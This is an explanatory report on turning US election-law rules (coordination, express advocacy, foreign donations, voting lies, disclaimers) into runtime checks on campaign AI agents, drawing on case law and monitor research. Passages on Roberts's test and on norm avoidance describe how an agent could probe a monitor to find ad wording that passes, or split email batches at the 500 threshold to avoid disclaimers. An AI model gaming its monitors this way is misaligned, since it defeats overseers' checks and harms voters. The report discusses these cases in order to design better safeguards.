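# Specifying prohibited electoral interference by AI agents

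## What election rules would ask of an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model and tools to take actions, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns and outside groups used agents to text voters, and used AI more widely to make advertisements and sort voter data. Election law already restricts many of these activities when people carry them out. For example, a group that spends unlimited sums in support of a candidate may not plan that spending with the candidate, and no campaign may take a donation from a foreign government. Specifying prohibited electoral interference means stating such restrictions precisely enough for software to check an agent's action against them before the action takes effect. This is easy for some election rules, but others depend on facts the software has no access to, or on words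 whose meaning lawyers still dispute.

### What campaigns use agents for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals, often set by users in ordinary language, and have access to tools such as a memory, a computer interface and a web browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, uses a stricter test. To be included, a system had to work with little oversight and break a high-level goal into steps, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. It also had to change its surroundings, not just converse, and handle loosely worded tasks outside a single narrow function.

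Many of the products that political vendors call agents would probably fail that last requirement. The typical product is a texting assistant that answers voters using only the website, speeches and press releases the campaign has loaded into it, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. A Republican strategist says in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that a person almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells one of these systems, promises replies within 30 seconds in any language, which is too fast for a lawyer to review them first. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, has a second bot check the first one's drafts.

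Campaign texts reach many people but start few conversations. Vector told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to some 35,000 conversations. One House candidate in West Virginia texted 23,000 people and had a real exchange with about 400. Campaigns still pay for texting. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, spent $170,000 on a texting platform, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*.

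Outside groups use the same products. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to build a virtual assistant that texted undecided voters in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 answered. Deseret News (2026) reports that the whole effort took under three weeks. When asked about it, Taylor's campaign said it could not control what outside groups did in the race, an answer that has legal as well as political meaning.

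More money went into advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, estimates that at least $187 million was spent on AI-generated spots in the midterms, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) describes two that outside groups bought. One, from the political action committee Front Line Action, showed El-Sayed laughing at cards reading "Death to America" and carried an AI disclaimer. The other, from the Senate Leadership Fund, put Georgia's Senator Jon Ossoff in a beauty salon and had no AI disclaimer. Here ad makers used AI as a production tool, which falls short of an agent making and placing an ad unaided.

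The software is closer to acting alone behind the scenes. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), written by an investor in Democratic campaign technology, describes a congressional campaign that connected its database to Anthropic's model Claude so that any staff member could ask questions about live field data in plain language. The consultancy Anchor Change describes a workflow then being built, in which a canvasser dictates a short memo after a doorstep conversation. An agent then transcribes the memo, labels its topics, drafts a reply to the voter that sounds like the candidate and leaves it ready in the texting tool. Fundraising may come next. Higher Ground Labs' *Agentic AI Open Call* describes an agent that the investor hopes start-ups will build, which would research a donor, write the appeal, send it at a well-chosen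 moment and update the records, but it doesn't report that any such agent is in use.

Only a minority of political consultants used AI agents in the spring of 2026, though most had at least heard of them. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). It found that 57 percent used AI daily, up from 34 percent a year before, but only 13 percent actively used agentic tools, which the questionnaire described as performing multi-step tasks on their own. Another 26 percent had experimented with them. Anchor Change found similar results in May among 68 campaign professionals, 18 percent of whom used chatbots or automated replies to voters.

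### An example agent

In this example, a super PAC uses an agent somewhat more advanced than these products. A super PAC is a committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates, and this one supports a candidate for the US Senate. It is the agent's principal, the organisation the agent acts for. A staff member gives the agent a goal, such as raising turnout among likely supporters in three counties for no more than $200,000, and the agent picks the steps. The agent has five tools.

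| Tool | What a proposed action contains | A legally important fact it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Query a voter file (a database of registered voters) | The query and the records it returns | Where the group got its data |
| Generate media | The instructions and the finished image, audio or video | Whether the person shown ever said those words |
| Send messages | The text, the recipients, the time of sending | Whether the polling place it names is still open |
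| Buy advertisements | The ad, the audience, the dates, the price | Whether the candidate's staff asked for it |
| Process donations | The donor's name, address, amount and card details | The donor's citizenship or immigration status |

A monitor is software that sits between the agent and its tools. It tests each proposed action and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Each test is called a runtime check. The monitor can read the proposed action and the action log, which records in order what the agent has done, seen and been told. It cannot use a fact that is in neither place unless somebody supplies it, and the right-hand column of the table contains many such facts.

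### The actors and the money

A candidate committee is the organisation a candidate registers to raise and spend money for the campaign. Party committees do the same for a party across many races. Super PACs are separate from both and can raise and spend unlimited amounts in federal races. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) attributes this to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, though it took a second ruling that year, from a federal appeals court, to lift the limits on what groups that only spend independently could raise. Vendors such as Convos sell services to any of these organisations, and platforms such as social networks and broadcasters carry the messages.

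The Federal Election Commission (FEC) writes the detailed rules for presidential and congressional campaigns and enforces them through civil penalties. State agencies cover state contests, so the Wisconsin court race was outside the FEC's jurisdiction. An AI company can be both a source of political money and a supplier to campaigns. The Los Angeles Times traces $20 million in one network of political groups to Anthropic and $25 million in a rival network to OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife. Campaigns of both parties also buy the two companies' models as ordinary software.

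The word "agent" is ambiguous here. In election law, it means a legal agent, a person authorised to act for somebody else, and this meaning is much older than the software one.

Most of federal campaign finance law depends on the difference between a contribution and an independent expenditure. A contribution is money or anything else of value that someone gives to influence a federal election. Congress limits contributions to candidates: in the 2026 cycle, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, and a super PAC could give nothing. An independent expenditure is spending on a message that expressly calls for the election or defeat of an identified candidate, and that the spender has not coordinated with the candidate, the candidate's committee, a party or any of their legal agents. Since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, the Supreme Court has held that government may limit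 contributions but not independent expenditures, reasoning that money spent without the candidate's involvement carries less risk of a corrupt exchange.

Suppose the example agent spends $50,000 on texts that urge people to vote for the Senate candidate. If nobody at the super PAC has coordinated them with the campaign, the texts are an independent expenditure, and the super PAC could legally spend ten times as much. If the candidate's manager asked for the texts over lunch, the same $50,000 is an illegal contribution. The wording, recipients and price are the same in both cases, and the agent's tool calls contain no record of the lunch, so nobody could tell from those calls alone whether the spending was legal.

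Four bodies of law apply most directly to an agent like this one. Coordination rules treat an outsider's spending as a contribution if the outsider arranged it with a campaign or party. Foreign-influence law bars foreign nationals from giving or spending money in federal, state or local elections. The term covers foreign governments, parties and organisations, as well as people who are not US citizens, US nationals or lawful permanent residents. Some states forbid knowingly false statements about when, where or how to vote, and federal prosecutors have used civil-rights law against the same conduct. About 30 states, by NHPR's count, have laws on deepfakes in campaign ads, meaning realistic synthetic or altered media that show people saying or doing things they did not. Not all of these laws require a disclaimer.

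### Words with open edges

Even when a monitor knows every fact, the words of a rule may not settle the case. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this property of language open texture. His example, retold in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024), was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the park. The rule clearly covers cars and motorcycles. It is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, or an ambulance on its way to a heart attack. Hart's critic Lon Fuller added the case of a military truck that somebody wants to mount as a memorial. Writing more definitions helps less than one might expect, because the words in them have open texture too. On Hart's account, a term has a settled core, where an official just applies it, and a penumbra of disputed cases, where the official has to exercise discretion in light of the rule's purpose and setting.

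"Express advocacy", the kind of speech an independent expenditure must contain, also has clear cases and borderline ones. In *Buckley* the Court gave examples such as "vote for", "elect" and "defeat", so "Vote for Val Hoyle on Tuesday" clearly qualifies. FEC regulations also cover messages that a reasonable person could only understand as urging a candidate's election or defeat. The line "Val Hoyle doesn't back down", which the Los Angeles Times quotes from an ad backing the Oregon congresswoman before her primary, is harder to classify. Its timing and praise suggest electoral advocacy, but it doesn't tell anyone to vote, and a word list would miss it. A cautious super PAC might report the ad as an independent expenditure to limit its risk, but that wouldn't clarify what the term means.

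Courts and agencies decide a rule's borderline cases one at a time. They resolve later disputes by comparing them with similar earlier ones, which is how, in Caputo's reading of Hart, a loosely worded rule becomes predictable over time. That process needs somebody to decide the cases, but by August 2026 the FEC had lacked a quorum for over a year, as an interviewer notes in Campaigns & Elections' *California's Top Politics Watchdog on AI and Influencers* (2026). In the same interview, Adam Silver of California's Fair Political Practices Commission explains that if his agency read the state's AI-disclaimer requirement to cover every ad that uses AI in any way, the label would be everywhere and voters would ignore it. A very narrow reading would keep from them information they expect to have. The wording alone doesn't dictate either reading, so a programmer who had to code the rule before the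 agency interpreted it would have to choose one in the agency's place.

### Three questions for every rule

These difficulties suggest three questions to put to any election rule before handing it to a monitor:

- Is the condition defined?
- Can the monitor observe it?
- Can the monitor decide it before the action takes effect?

They work best on the separate conditions inside a rule, since one statute often mixes easy conditions with hard ones. Programmers call a condition with a yes-or-no answer a predicate. *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* (The Dallas Express, 2026) describes Texas's 2019 deepfake law as applying only to state-level races, only within 30 days of an election, and only with proof of intent to deceive. The example agent's monitor could check the race and the date using the ad order and a calendar. The agent's candidate is running for the US Senate, so the law does not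 apply and the check would end there. For a state race in October, the monitor would still have to check for intent to deceive. The order doesn't mention intent, and it is an odd thing to look for when software composed the video.

An agent may also be unable to tell whether a well-defined condition is met. Federal law defines "foreign national" precisely, but a donation form shows only a name, an address, a card number and perhaps a ticked box.

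A text message naming a polling place may be correct when the agent schedules it on Monday and wrong when it arrives on Tuesday, if the county has moved the site overnight. The message can't be recalled, so the agent has to check it against current records at the moment of sending. There is more time to check a donation, because FEC rules let a committee's treasurer deposit a contribution of doubtful legality, look into it, and refund it within 30 days if the doubt remains.

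The remedy depends on whether the problem is an undefined term, a fact the monitor can't observe, or too little time to check. Only a legislature, a court or an agency can settle an undefined term. A super PAC can help with unobservable facts by requiring its staff to log their contacts with the campaign where the monitor can read them, though a manager who made improper arrangements in person has a strong incentive to leave them out. It can also allow more time by holding messages for review, but it then loses the 30-second replies that vendors use to sell these agents.

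## How courts separate protected persuasion from conduct that can be banned

Undefined terms cause more trouble in election law than in most fields, because the US Constitution limits how loosely a legislature may write a rule about political speech. When a law restricts such speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws meet this test. Under the separate vagueness doctrine, courts strike down a criminal law if a person of ordinary intelligence could not tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. Courts expect even more precision when a law restricts speech, since people who can't tell what is illegal tend to avoid lawful speech too.

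Judges developed both doctrines for human speakers, but some of the resulting rules look a little like software specifications, with lists of phrases, date windows and tie-breakers.

### Buckley's word list

In 1974 Congress made it a crime for an individual or outside group to spend more than $1,000 a year "relative to a clearly identified candidate". The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that a single quarter-page advertisement in a major city newspaper would exceed this cap. The law defined "expenditure", "clearly identified" and "candidate", but not "relative to".

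The Court could read the phrase, in context, as "advocating the election or defeat of" a candidate. The appeals court had adopted that reading, but the justices thought it was still too vague. Candidates, especially incumbents, are closely tied to public issues, so an ad about a bill can be hard to tell from an ad about the senator who sponsored it. A test based on what the speaker intended or what listeners understood would make speakers' legal risk depend on how their audience interpreted them. The Court therefore limited the cap to express advocacy, and a footnote gave examples that lawyers call the "magic words". They were "vote for", "elect", "support", "cast your ballot for" and "Smith for Congress" for support, and "vote against", "defeat" and "reject" for opposition.

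The Court made the cap precise and then struck it down, partly because the precise version would not work. Anyone could spend without limit by leaving out the magic words, and the Court thought it naive to expect people trying to buy influence to find this difficult. The narrow reading survived in the disclosure rules and is the origin of the express-advocacy requirement in today's definition of an independent expenditure.

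Advertisers soon proved the Court right. By the 2000 election, 130 groups were spending an estimated $500 million or more on over 1,100 "issue ads" that avoided the magic words, according to the evidence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McConnell v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2003). Almost all of these ads ran in the 60 days before an election. The Court saw little difference between an ad that urged viewers to "vote against Jane Doe" and one that condemned her record and then urged them to call her and tell her what they thought. Candidates' own ads are perhaps better evidence that the magic words were unnecessary. Only 4 percent of those ads used them in 1998 and 5 percent in 2000, even though candidates gained no legal advantage by avoiding them.

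In 2002 Congress tried a different kind of precision, barring corporations and unions from using their general funds for "electioneering communications", a category that depends on dates and audiences. Under the Federal Election Commission's definition, the ad must run on broadcast, cable or satellite, refer to a clearly identified federal candidate, and air within 60 days before a general election or 30 days before a primary. For a congressional race, it must also be able to reach at least 50,000 people in the state or district. A monitor could check nearly all of this from the ad order, a calendar and public data. Advertisers also have a safe harbour, which gives them a complete defence if the Federal Communications Commission's website shows that the ad can't reach enough people. But the definition leaves out text messages and online ads, which are most of what the example agent sends.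 It also covered ads about legislation, which brought the law back to the Supreme Court.

### One advertisement, two tests

In July 2004 an anti-abortion group, Wisconsin Right to Life, began airing a radio ad called "Wedding". A pastor asks who is giving away the bride, and her father delays answering by giving tips on installing drywall. A narrator then accuses a group of senators of unfairly using the filibuster to block votes on judicial nominees. The ad ends by asking listeners to contact Wisconsin's two senators, Russ Feingold and Herb Kohl, and tell them to oppose the filibuster. Because Feingold was up for re-election, the group could no longer legally pay for the ad from its general funds starting on August 15, which was 30 days before the primary.

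"Wedding" is allowed under *Buckley*'s list because its script contains none of the phrases. A search for single words would wrongly flag the ad, because the "yes" or "no" vote it mentions is in the Senate and its "qualified candidates" are would-be judges.

Chief Justice John Roberts proposed a broader test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc.* (2007). An ad is equivalent to express advocacy only if it is open to "no reasonable interpretation other than" an appeal to vote for or against a particular candidate. Roberts thought Wisconsin Right to Life's ad "Wedding" plainly didn't meet this test. In it, the group took a position on a legislative issue and asked the public to contact officials about it, without mentioning an election, a party or a challenger, commenting on anyone's fitness for office, or stating which side Feingold was on. Justice David Souter,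 writing for the four dissenters, believed that anyone who heard the group's ads would know they meant "vote against Feingold".

Small changes to the ending show how the tests differ. Only the first version below aired; the others are hypothetical.

| Ending of the ad | *Buckley*'s word list | Roberts's test |
|---|---|---|
| "Contact Senators Feingold and Kohl and tell them to oppose the filibuster." | Not covered | Not covered, according to Roberts |
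| "Senator Feingold keeps blocking good judges. Call him and tell him what you think." | Not covered | Arguable: it attacks his record but asks for a phone call |
| "Senator Feingold keeps blocking good judges. Remember that at the polls." | Not covered | Probably covered: it asks listeners to act on his record when they vote |
| "Vote against Senator Feingold." | Covered | Covered |

The word list is easy to program, but the third ending would get past it. An agent makes this evasion easier because a language model told to avoid eight phrases can write hundreds of alternatives, and if it can see which drafts the monitor blocks, it can find ones that pass. Roberts's test is harder to get around, but somebody has to judge what a reasonable interpretation is, and judges could disagree about the second ending.

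Some features of Roberts's test do suit a monitor. The speaker's intent is irrelevant. Roberts rejected an intent test because it could make the same ad legal for one group and criminal for another, and because it invites intrusive litigation. In this case, the FEC and its allies had questioned five of the group's staff and consultants under oath. Context should seldom matter beyond basic background, such as whether the issue is before Congress. The speaker wins debatable cases. Nearly everything a monitor would need is therefore in the ad itself, so the remaining difficulty is the meaning of "reasonable".

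Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but not the test. He argued that speakers should not have to risk a felony prosecution on a prediction about what a judge, or worse a jury, would find reasonable. Clear tests were available, including *Buckley*'s, but he thought any of them would exempt so many ads that the 2002 ban could not stand. Roberts replied that his test protected more speech than the one the group had proposed and was no vaguer, though Scalia had called the group's test clear. Scalia seems to have described Roberts's test accurately, but his objection matters less when the penalty is a fine for filing late. The Court struck down the ban in *Citizens United* in 2010.

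The Federal Election Commission's definition of express advocacy, 11 CFR 100.22, dates from 1995 and still contains a similar pair of tests. Paragraph (a) covers phrases like those in *Buckley*, as well as slogans that in context can only urge a vote, such as "Nixon's the One" and "Carter '76". Software could not apply this paragraph with a word list alone, because it would also need information about who Nixon was and that he was running. Paragraph (b) contains the reasonable-person test that makes the Val Hoyle ad hard to classify. The message must be read as a whole, with limited reference to outside events such as how close the election is. Its electoral part must be unmistakable, and reasonable people must be unable to disagree about whether it encourages a vote or some other action. The federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states held paragraph (b) unconstitutional in 2001,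 then relied on Roberts's test to uphold it in 2012.

This classification affects what the example super PAC must report. Once its independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, it must report them to the FEC by the end of the second day after. In the last 20 days before the election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the report is due the following day. A monitor can add up the spending and track the deadlines, but only after a person or system has decided which ads count as independent expenditures.

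### Lies in general and lies in campaigns

Courts can protect demonstrably false statements as well as advocacy, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, had introduced himself at a meeting as a holder of the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made this lie a crime. Nobody disputed that the statement was false, but the Court struck down the law by six votes to three.

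In *Alvarez*, Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, found no general exception to the First Amendment for false statements. Government may punish lies such as fraud, defamation and perjury, but those laws protect something besides truth, such as a victim's money or reputation or the integrity of a trial. Kennedy feared that if government could punish Alvarez's lie regardless of where or to whom he told it, it could make lying a crime on an endless list of subjects. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan supplied the other two votes on narrower grounds. They applied intermediate scrutiny and suggested that Congress could write a valid law limited to lies that cause specific harm or are told in settings where harm is likely. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, gives financial loss to the people deceived as an example of the harm they had in mind. No single standard had five votes,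 so lower courts had to work out how *Alvarez* applied to campaigns.

Many state laws depended on where courts drew the line. In *State Regulation of Election-Related Speech in the U.S.*, Ardia, Ringel and Scatterday (2021) counted 38 states that directly regulated false election speech. Sixteen had laws on false statements about candidates, 14 on ballot measures and 13 on voting requirements or procedures. Seventeen states had at least one law that applied even to speakers who had no reason to know their statements were false.

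The general bans did badly in court. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law against false statements about ballot questions. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the law covered only people who knew their statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, reasoning that *Alvarez* had not involved political speech, where protection is strongest. Anyone could file a complaint, so an opponent who disagreed with a truthful speaker might draw them into a legal proceeding mid-campaign.

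*Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* arose from a billboard that an anti-abortion group planned in 2010. It would have said that Steve Driehaus, an Ohio congressman, had voted for taxpayer-funded abortion, because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the state elections commission, and a panel found probable cause that the group had broken Ohio's law on false campaign statements. The Supreme Court decided in 2014 only that the group could challenge the law. A district court then struck it down, and an appeals court agreed in 2016, objecting that the law covered immaterial falsehoods, let frivolous complaints through and did not guarantee a final ruling before election day. Checking facts wouldn't have settled the dispute over the billboard. The vote was a matter of public record, but the two sides disagreed about whether the act's subsidies should be described as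 funding abortion.

Massachusetts lost a similar case in its highest court in 2015, after a state representative used the state's law against the chairwoman of a committee that had published critical brochures. Ardia and Ringel recount in *First Amendment Limits on State Laws Targeting Election Misinformation* (2022) that the court accepted free and fair elections as a compelling interest, but found the law so broad that people could easily use it to undermine the elections it was supposed to protect. They expect narrower laws to fare better, including those aimed at defamation, fraud, voter intimidation or harm to the election process. In 1998, Florida's supreme court upheld the state's ban on false claims of incumbency or endorsement. More recent challenges to deepfake laws, such as *Kohls v. Bonta* and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, raise the same issues.

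### What Mansky requires

*Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) concerned a Minnesota law that barred voters from wearing a "political badge, political button, or other political insignia" inside a polling place and left election workers to decide what was political. In 2010, workers turned away Andrew Cilek, who was wearing a Tea Party shirt and a "Please I.D. Me" button, but eventually let him vote.

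A polling place is government property set aside for voting, so the state only had to show that its restriction was reasonable, rather than pass strict scrutiny. The Court struck the restriction down by seven votes to two because the state could not clearly define what it covered. The state's lawyer told the justices that a shirt printed with the Second Amendment would be banned and one with the First Amendment allowed. Official guidance extended the ban to material promoting any group with "recognizable political views", which could include many organisations. Roberts, writing for the Court, accepted that election workers need some discretion but held that "objective, workable standards" must guide it. He pointed to clearer laws elsewhere, such as California's, which bars displays advocating for or against a candidate or measure.

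A software monitor could apply much of a rule like California's by comparing a shirt with the list of names and measures on the ballot. One of Roberts's objections to Minnesota's rule was that an election worker would have to remember every candidate's and party's positions to enforce it fairly. A monitor might overcome that objection, since software can easily store those positions. But it would still have to decide whether "Support Our Troops" is a political message when a candidate has talked about veterans' benefits.

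The state also argued that the "Please I.D. Me" buttons might mislead voters into thinking they needed photo identification. Roberts answered in a footnote that he did not doubt a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures, though Minnesota's ban on "political" items was not such a law. The remark wasn't necessary to the decision, so it doesn't bind lower courts, but it is the Court's clearest indication that government may ban a particular kind of election lie.

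*Does a Civil Rights Law Prohibit Lies About Voting?* (Jurecic, 2024) describes Douglass Mackey's appeal of his federal conviction over a 2016 tweet telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text. Mackey's own lawyers conceded that their argument did not necessarily rule out a narrow law against knowing lies about the time, place and manner of an election. The prosecutor tried to distinguish a lie that makes people think they have voted from one that changes how they think about voting. When a judge asked about a false report, on election morning, that a candidate had died, the prosecutor called it a grey area. A monitor could check the news and find such a report false, but that would not settle whether the law covered it. The appeals court overturned Mackey's conviction in 2025 because the evidence did not prove that he had joined a conspiracy.

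### Fair notice and machine checks

Definite terms make a ban more likely to satisfy the vagueness doctrine and easier to check at runtime. A ban on false claims of incumbency does reasonably well on both counts, because the public can understand it and an official list of officeholders usually shows whether a claim is true. But the legal doctrine and the runtime check differ in several ways.

A rule can be easy to check and still be unconstitutional. Roberts called the definition of electioneering communications clear, but the Court still refused to let the ban apply to the ad "Wedding" because the definition was too broad. The features that help a speech law survive in court also often make it harder to automate. A law is narrower if it requires that a speaker knew a statement was false, that the statement was material or that it caused specific harm, but an automated check can't establish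 these facts from a proposed text message alone.

Under the vagueness doctrine, courts ask whether an ordinary person could understand a rule. Ordinary people routinely manage with words like "reasonable", but a program needs a procedure for applying them. The First Amendment also restrains governments, not private organisations, so a super PAC may give its own agent a rule that no legislature could enact, such as never naming an opponent in the last 60 days before an election. This rule would be simple to check, but it would block a great deal of lawful campaigning.

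A language model could make the judgement instead. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently models apply rules written in ordinary language. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five openly available models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two especially loose rules, one of which required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of the conversations.

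The researchers then took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and told all the models to use the same judicial method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. They measured disagreement as entropy, which is zero when all the models agree and rises as they split. For a yes-or-no question, a four-to-one split scores about 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split about 0.97. Giving the models a shared method generally lowered average entropy, though some methods helped with one rule and not another.

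These rules were much looser than 11 CFR 100.22, so the disagreement rates would probably be lower for a monitor checking for express advocacy. A super PAC also needs readings that a court would accept, and five models following the same instruction may agree on one that a court would reject. Without instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly. If they also read the rules for campaign ads broadly, they would flag many ads that Roberts's tie-breaker protects, so a monitor meant to follow that test would need the tie-breaker in its instructions.

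## How a legal rule becomes a check on an agent's actions

One way to build a monitor is to instruct a language model how to read a rule. Most published monitors also use ordinary code, and nearly all follow the same steps in the same order. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor finds the rules that apply to that type of action and looks up the facts they depend on. It then works out whether each predicate is true and combines the answers into a decision to allow, block or refer the action. The action log records the outcome for later checks to use.

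The designs differ mainly in how they represent the rule. The earliest came from research on agents that did not use language.

### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and may try dangerous ones along the way. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, added a second program, called a shield, to the loop between the learner and its environment. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. In both cases, it should interfere as little as possible.

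Designers write the safety requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every step" and F means "eventually", so a rule that every ad must carry a disclaimer would be G(ad → disclaimer). Shields enforce safety properties, which are requirements that can only be violated within a finite number of steps and in a way that no later event can repair, as when an ad runs without its disclaimer. "The super PAC eventually reports its spending" is not a safety property, because the report could always come later, but it becomes one once the law sets a deadline.

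To build the shield, software turns the formula into a map of safe and unsafe states and combines it with a simplified model of the environment. The software treats the result as a game between the agent and the environment, and the shield keeps the agent in states from which it can always avoid the unsafe ones. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. The super PAC could face a similar problem in the last 20 days of a campaign, when its spending reports are due the next day. If nobody will be available to file tomorrow, a shield would stop a $50,000 purchase tonight, whereas a monitor that examined only the purchase would allow it because no report is overdue yet.

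Predicting what will happen next requires a model of the environment, which is easier to write for a car than for an agent that deals with voters, vendors and opponents. Monitors for language-model agents mostly have no such model and check only the proposed action and what has already happened.

### Exceptions, conflicts and duties after a breach

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) argues that temporal logic suits simple safety limits better than legal norms. One such norm bans proceeding through a red light, with an exception for turning right when it is safe. A program needs a rule stating that turning right counts as proceeding, or it won't link the exception to the ban. It also needs a definition of "safe", such as keeping a metre away from other objects.

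Neufeld's alternative is defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and "defeasible" means that contrary evidence can defeat a conclusion. The disclaimer requirement for political ads can illustrate its types of rule:

- A strict rule has no exceptions: a paid banner on somebody else's website counts as a public communication.
- A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it: a political committee's public communication must carry a disclaimer.
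- A defeater stops a conclusion without proving the opposite: if the message is on a pen with no room for a disclaimer, the obligation doesn't follow.

When rules conflict, a ranking determines which prevails. A normative supervisor, a program Neufeld and others introduced in 2021, translates the agent's situation into facts, adds the rules and passes both to a theorem prover. It then removes the actions that don't comply. If every action breaks some rule, the supervisor scores each by how much it violates the rules and recommends the least bad. A super PAC is in roughly that position if its report is due today and one figure is missing, since it must file either late or incomplete.

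In the 2022 paper, the supervisor trained a program to play Pac-Man by penalising it for forbidden moves. Earlier versions of the experiment had directly banned eating ghosts, which earns points in the game. This version required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and defined benevolence in separate rules. The program learned the same behaviour regardless of the size of the penalty.

Some duties arise only after a breach. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) discuss a cottage that must not have a fence. If it has one anyway, the fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea may have a fence of any colour. Standard deontic logic, the oldest formal system, can't represent these rules, because a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. Treating the white-fence rule as an exception doesn't work either,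 because "a fence is allowed if it is white" loses the original objection to having a fence at all. Election law contains similar pairs of duties. A committee may not accept a foreign national's donation, and if it discovers that it has, it must refund the money. A program that encoded the refund as an exception would allow the committee to take foreign donations as long as it returned them.

Hatschka and colleagues encode each duty as a penalty for ignoring it, with more important duties at higher levels. They use answer set programming, in which a solver finds the consistent sets of conclusions and keeps those with the lowest penalties. As a shield in Pac-Man, the encoding performed about as well as Neufeld's logic and, in their judgement, led to ethically better choices.

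Both methods need somebody to write the norms and exceptions by hand. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, tries to automate part of this with a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO. Advisers representing stakeholders, such as the user or law enforcement, argue for and against applying a norm in the current situation. A symbolic reasoning program determines which arguments prevail, and a learning agent pursues its task under that supervision. A separate algorithm extracts the arguments from data.

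Alcaraz also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms, for instance by creating circumstances in which a norm no longer applies. Election rules with numerical thresholds can be gamed this way. A political committee must include a disclaimer in its emails once it sends more than 500 that are substantially similar, so an agent that gets better results without the disclaimer might learn to stop at 500 and reword the message. Each batch would pass a simple check, which is one reason a monitor needs to count across actions.

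### Rules for single tool calls

Language-model agents are easier to supervise in one respect, since their tool calls usually arrive as structured data with named fields. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules about such calls. Each rule contains a triggering event, the predicates to check, and a response if all of them are true. Their introductory example holds a bank transfer for the user's approval unless the recipient is a family member. The super PAC's equivalent might be:

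```
rule @hold_unlabelled_ad
trigger BuyAd
check !has_disclaimer
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Other possible responses are to stop the agent, run a preset action, or ask the language model to reconsider.

Wang and colleagues tested rules for household robots, self-driving cars and agents that write code. Without the rules, the robot agent carried out hazardous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop, up to 79 percent of the time, depending on the category. With the rules it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The driving rules enforced real traffic laws, including a speed limit of 30 km/h in fog or rain, and the cars complied in every run of eight scenarios. The rules for the coding agent flagged 333 programs, and human reviewers judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

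The researchers wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the rules would probably do worse on unfamiliar cases. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87 percent of risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

Much of the later work uses τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which an agent must follow a company's written policy. Its airline tools will carry out a cancellation that the policy forbids and return no error message. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes four short checks, called gates, that read the airline's database before a change goes through. On 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised the success rate of a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task found almost the same gain.

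Nearly all of the improvement came from the gate that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. It fired 161 times and was right every time, whereas another gate was right only 5 percent of the time. The gates also let an action through if their code crashed. That avoids needless blocking, but a super PAC would probably want the ad to go to a person for review if a gate crashed.

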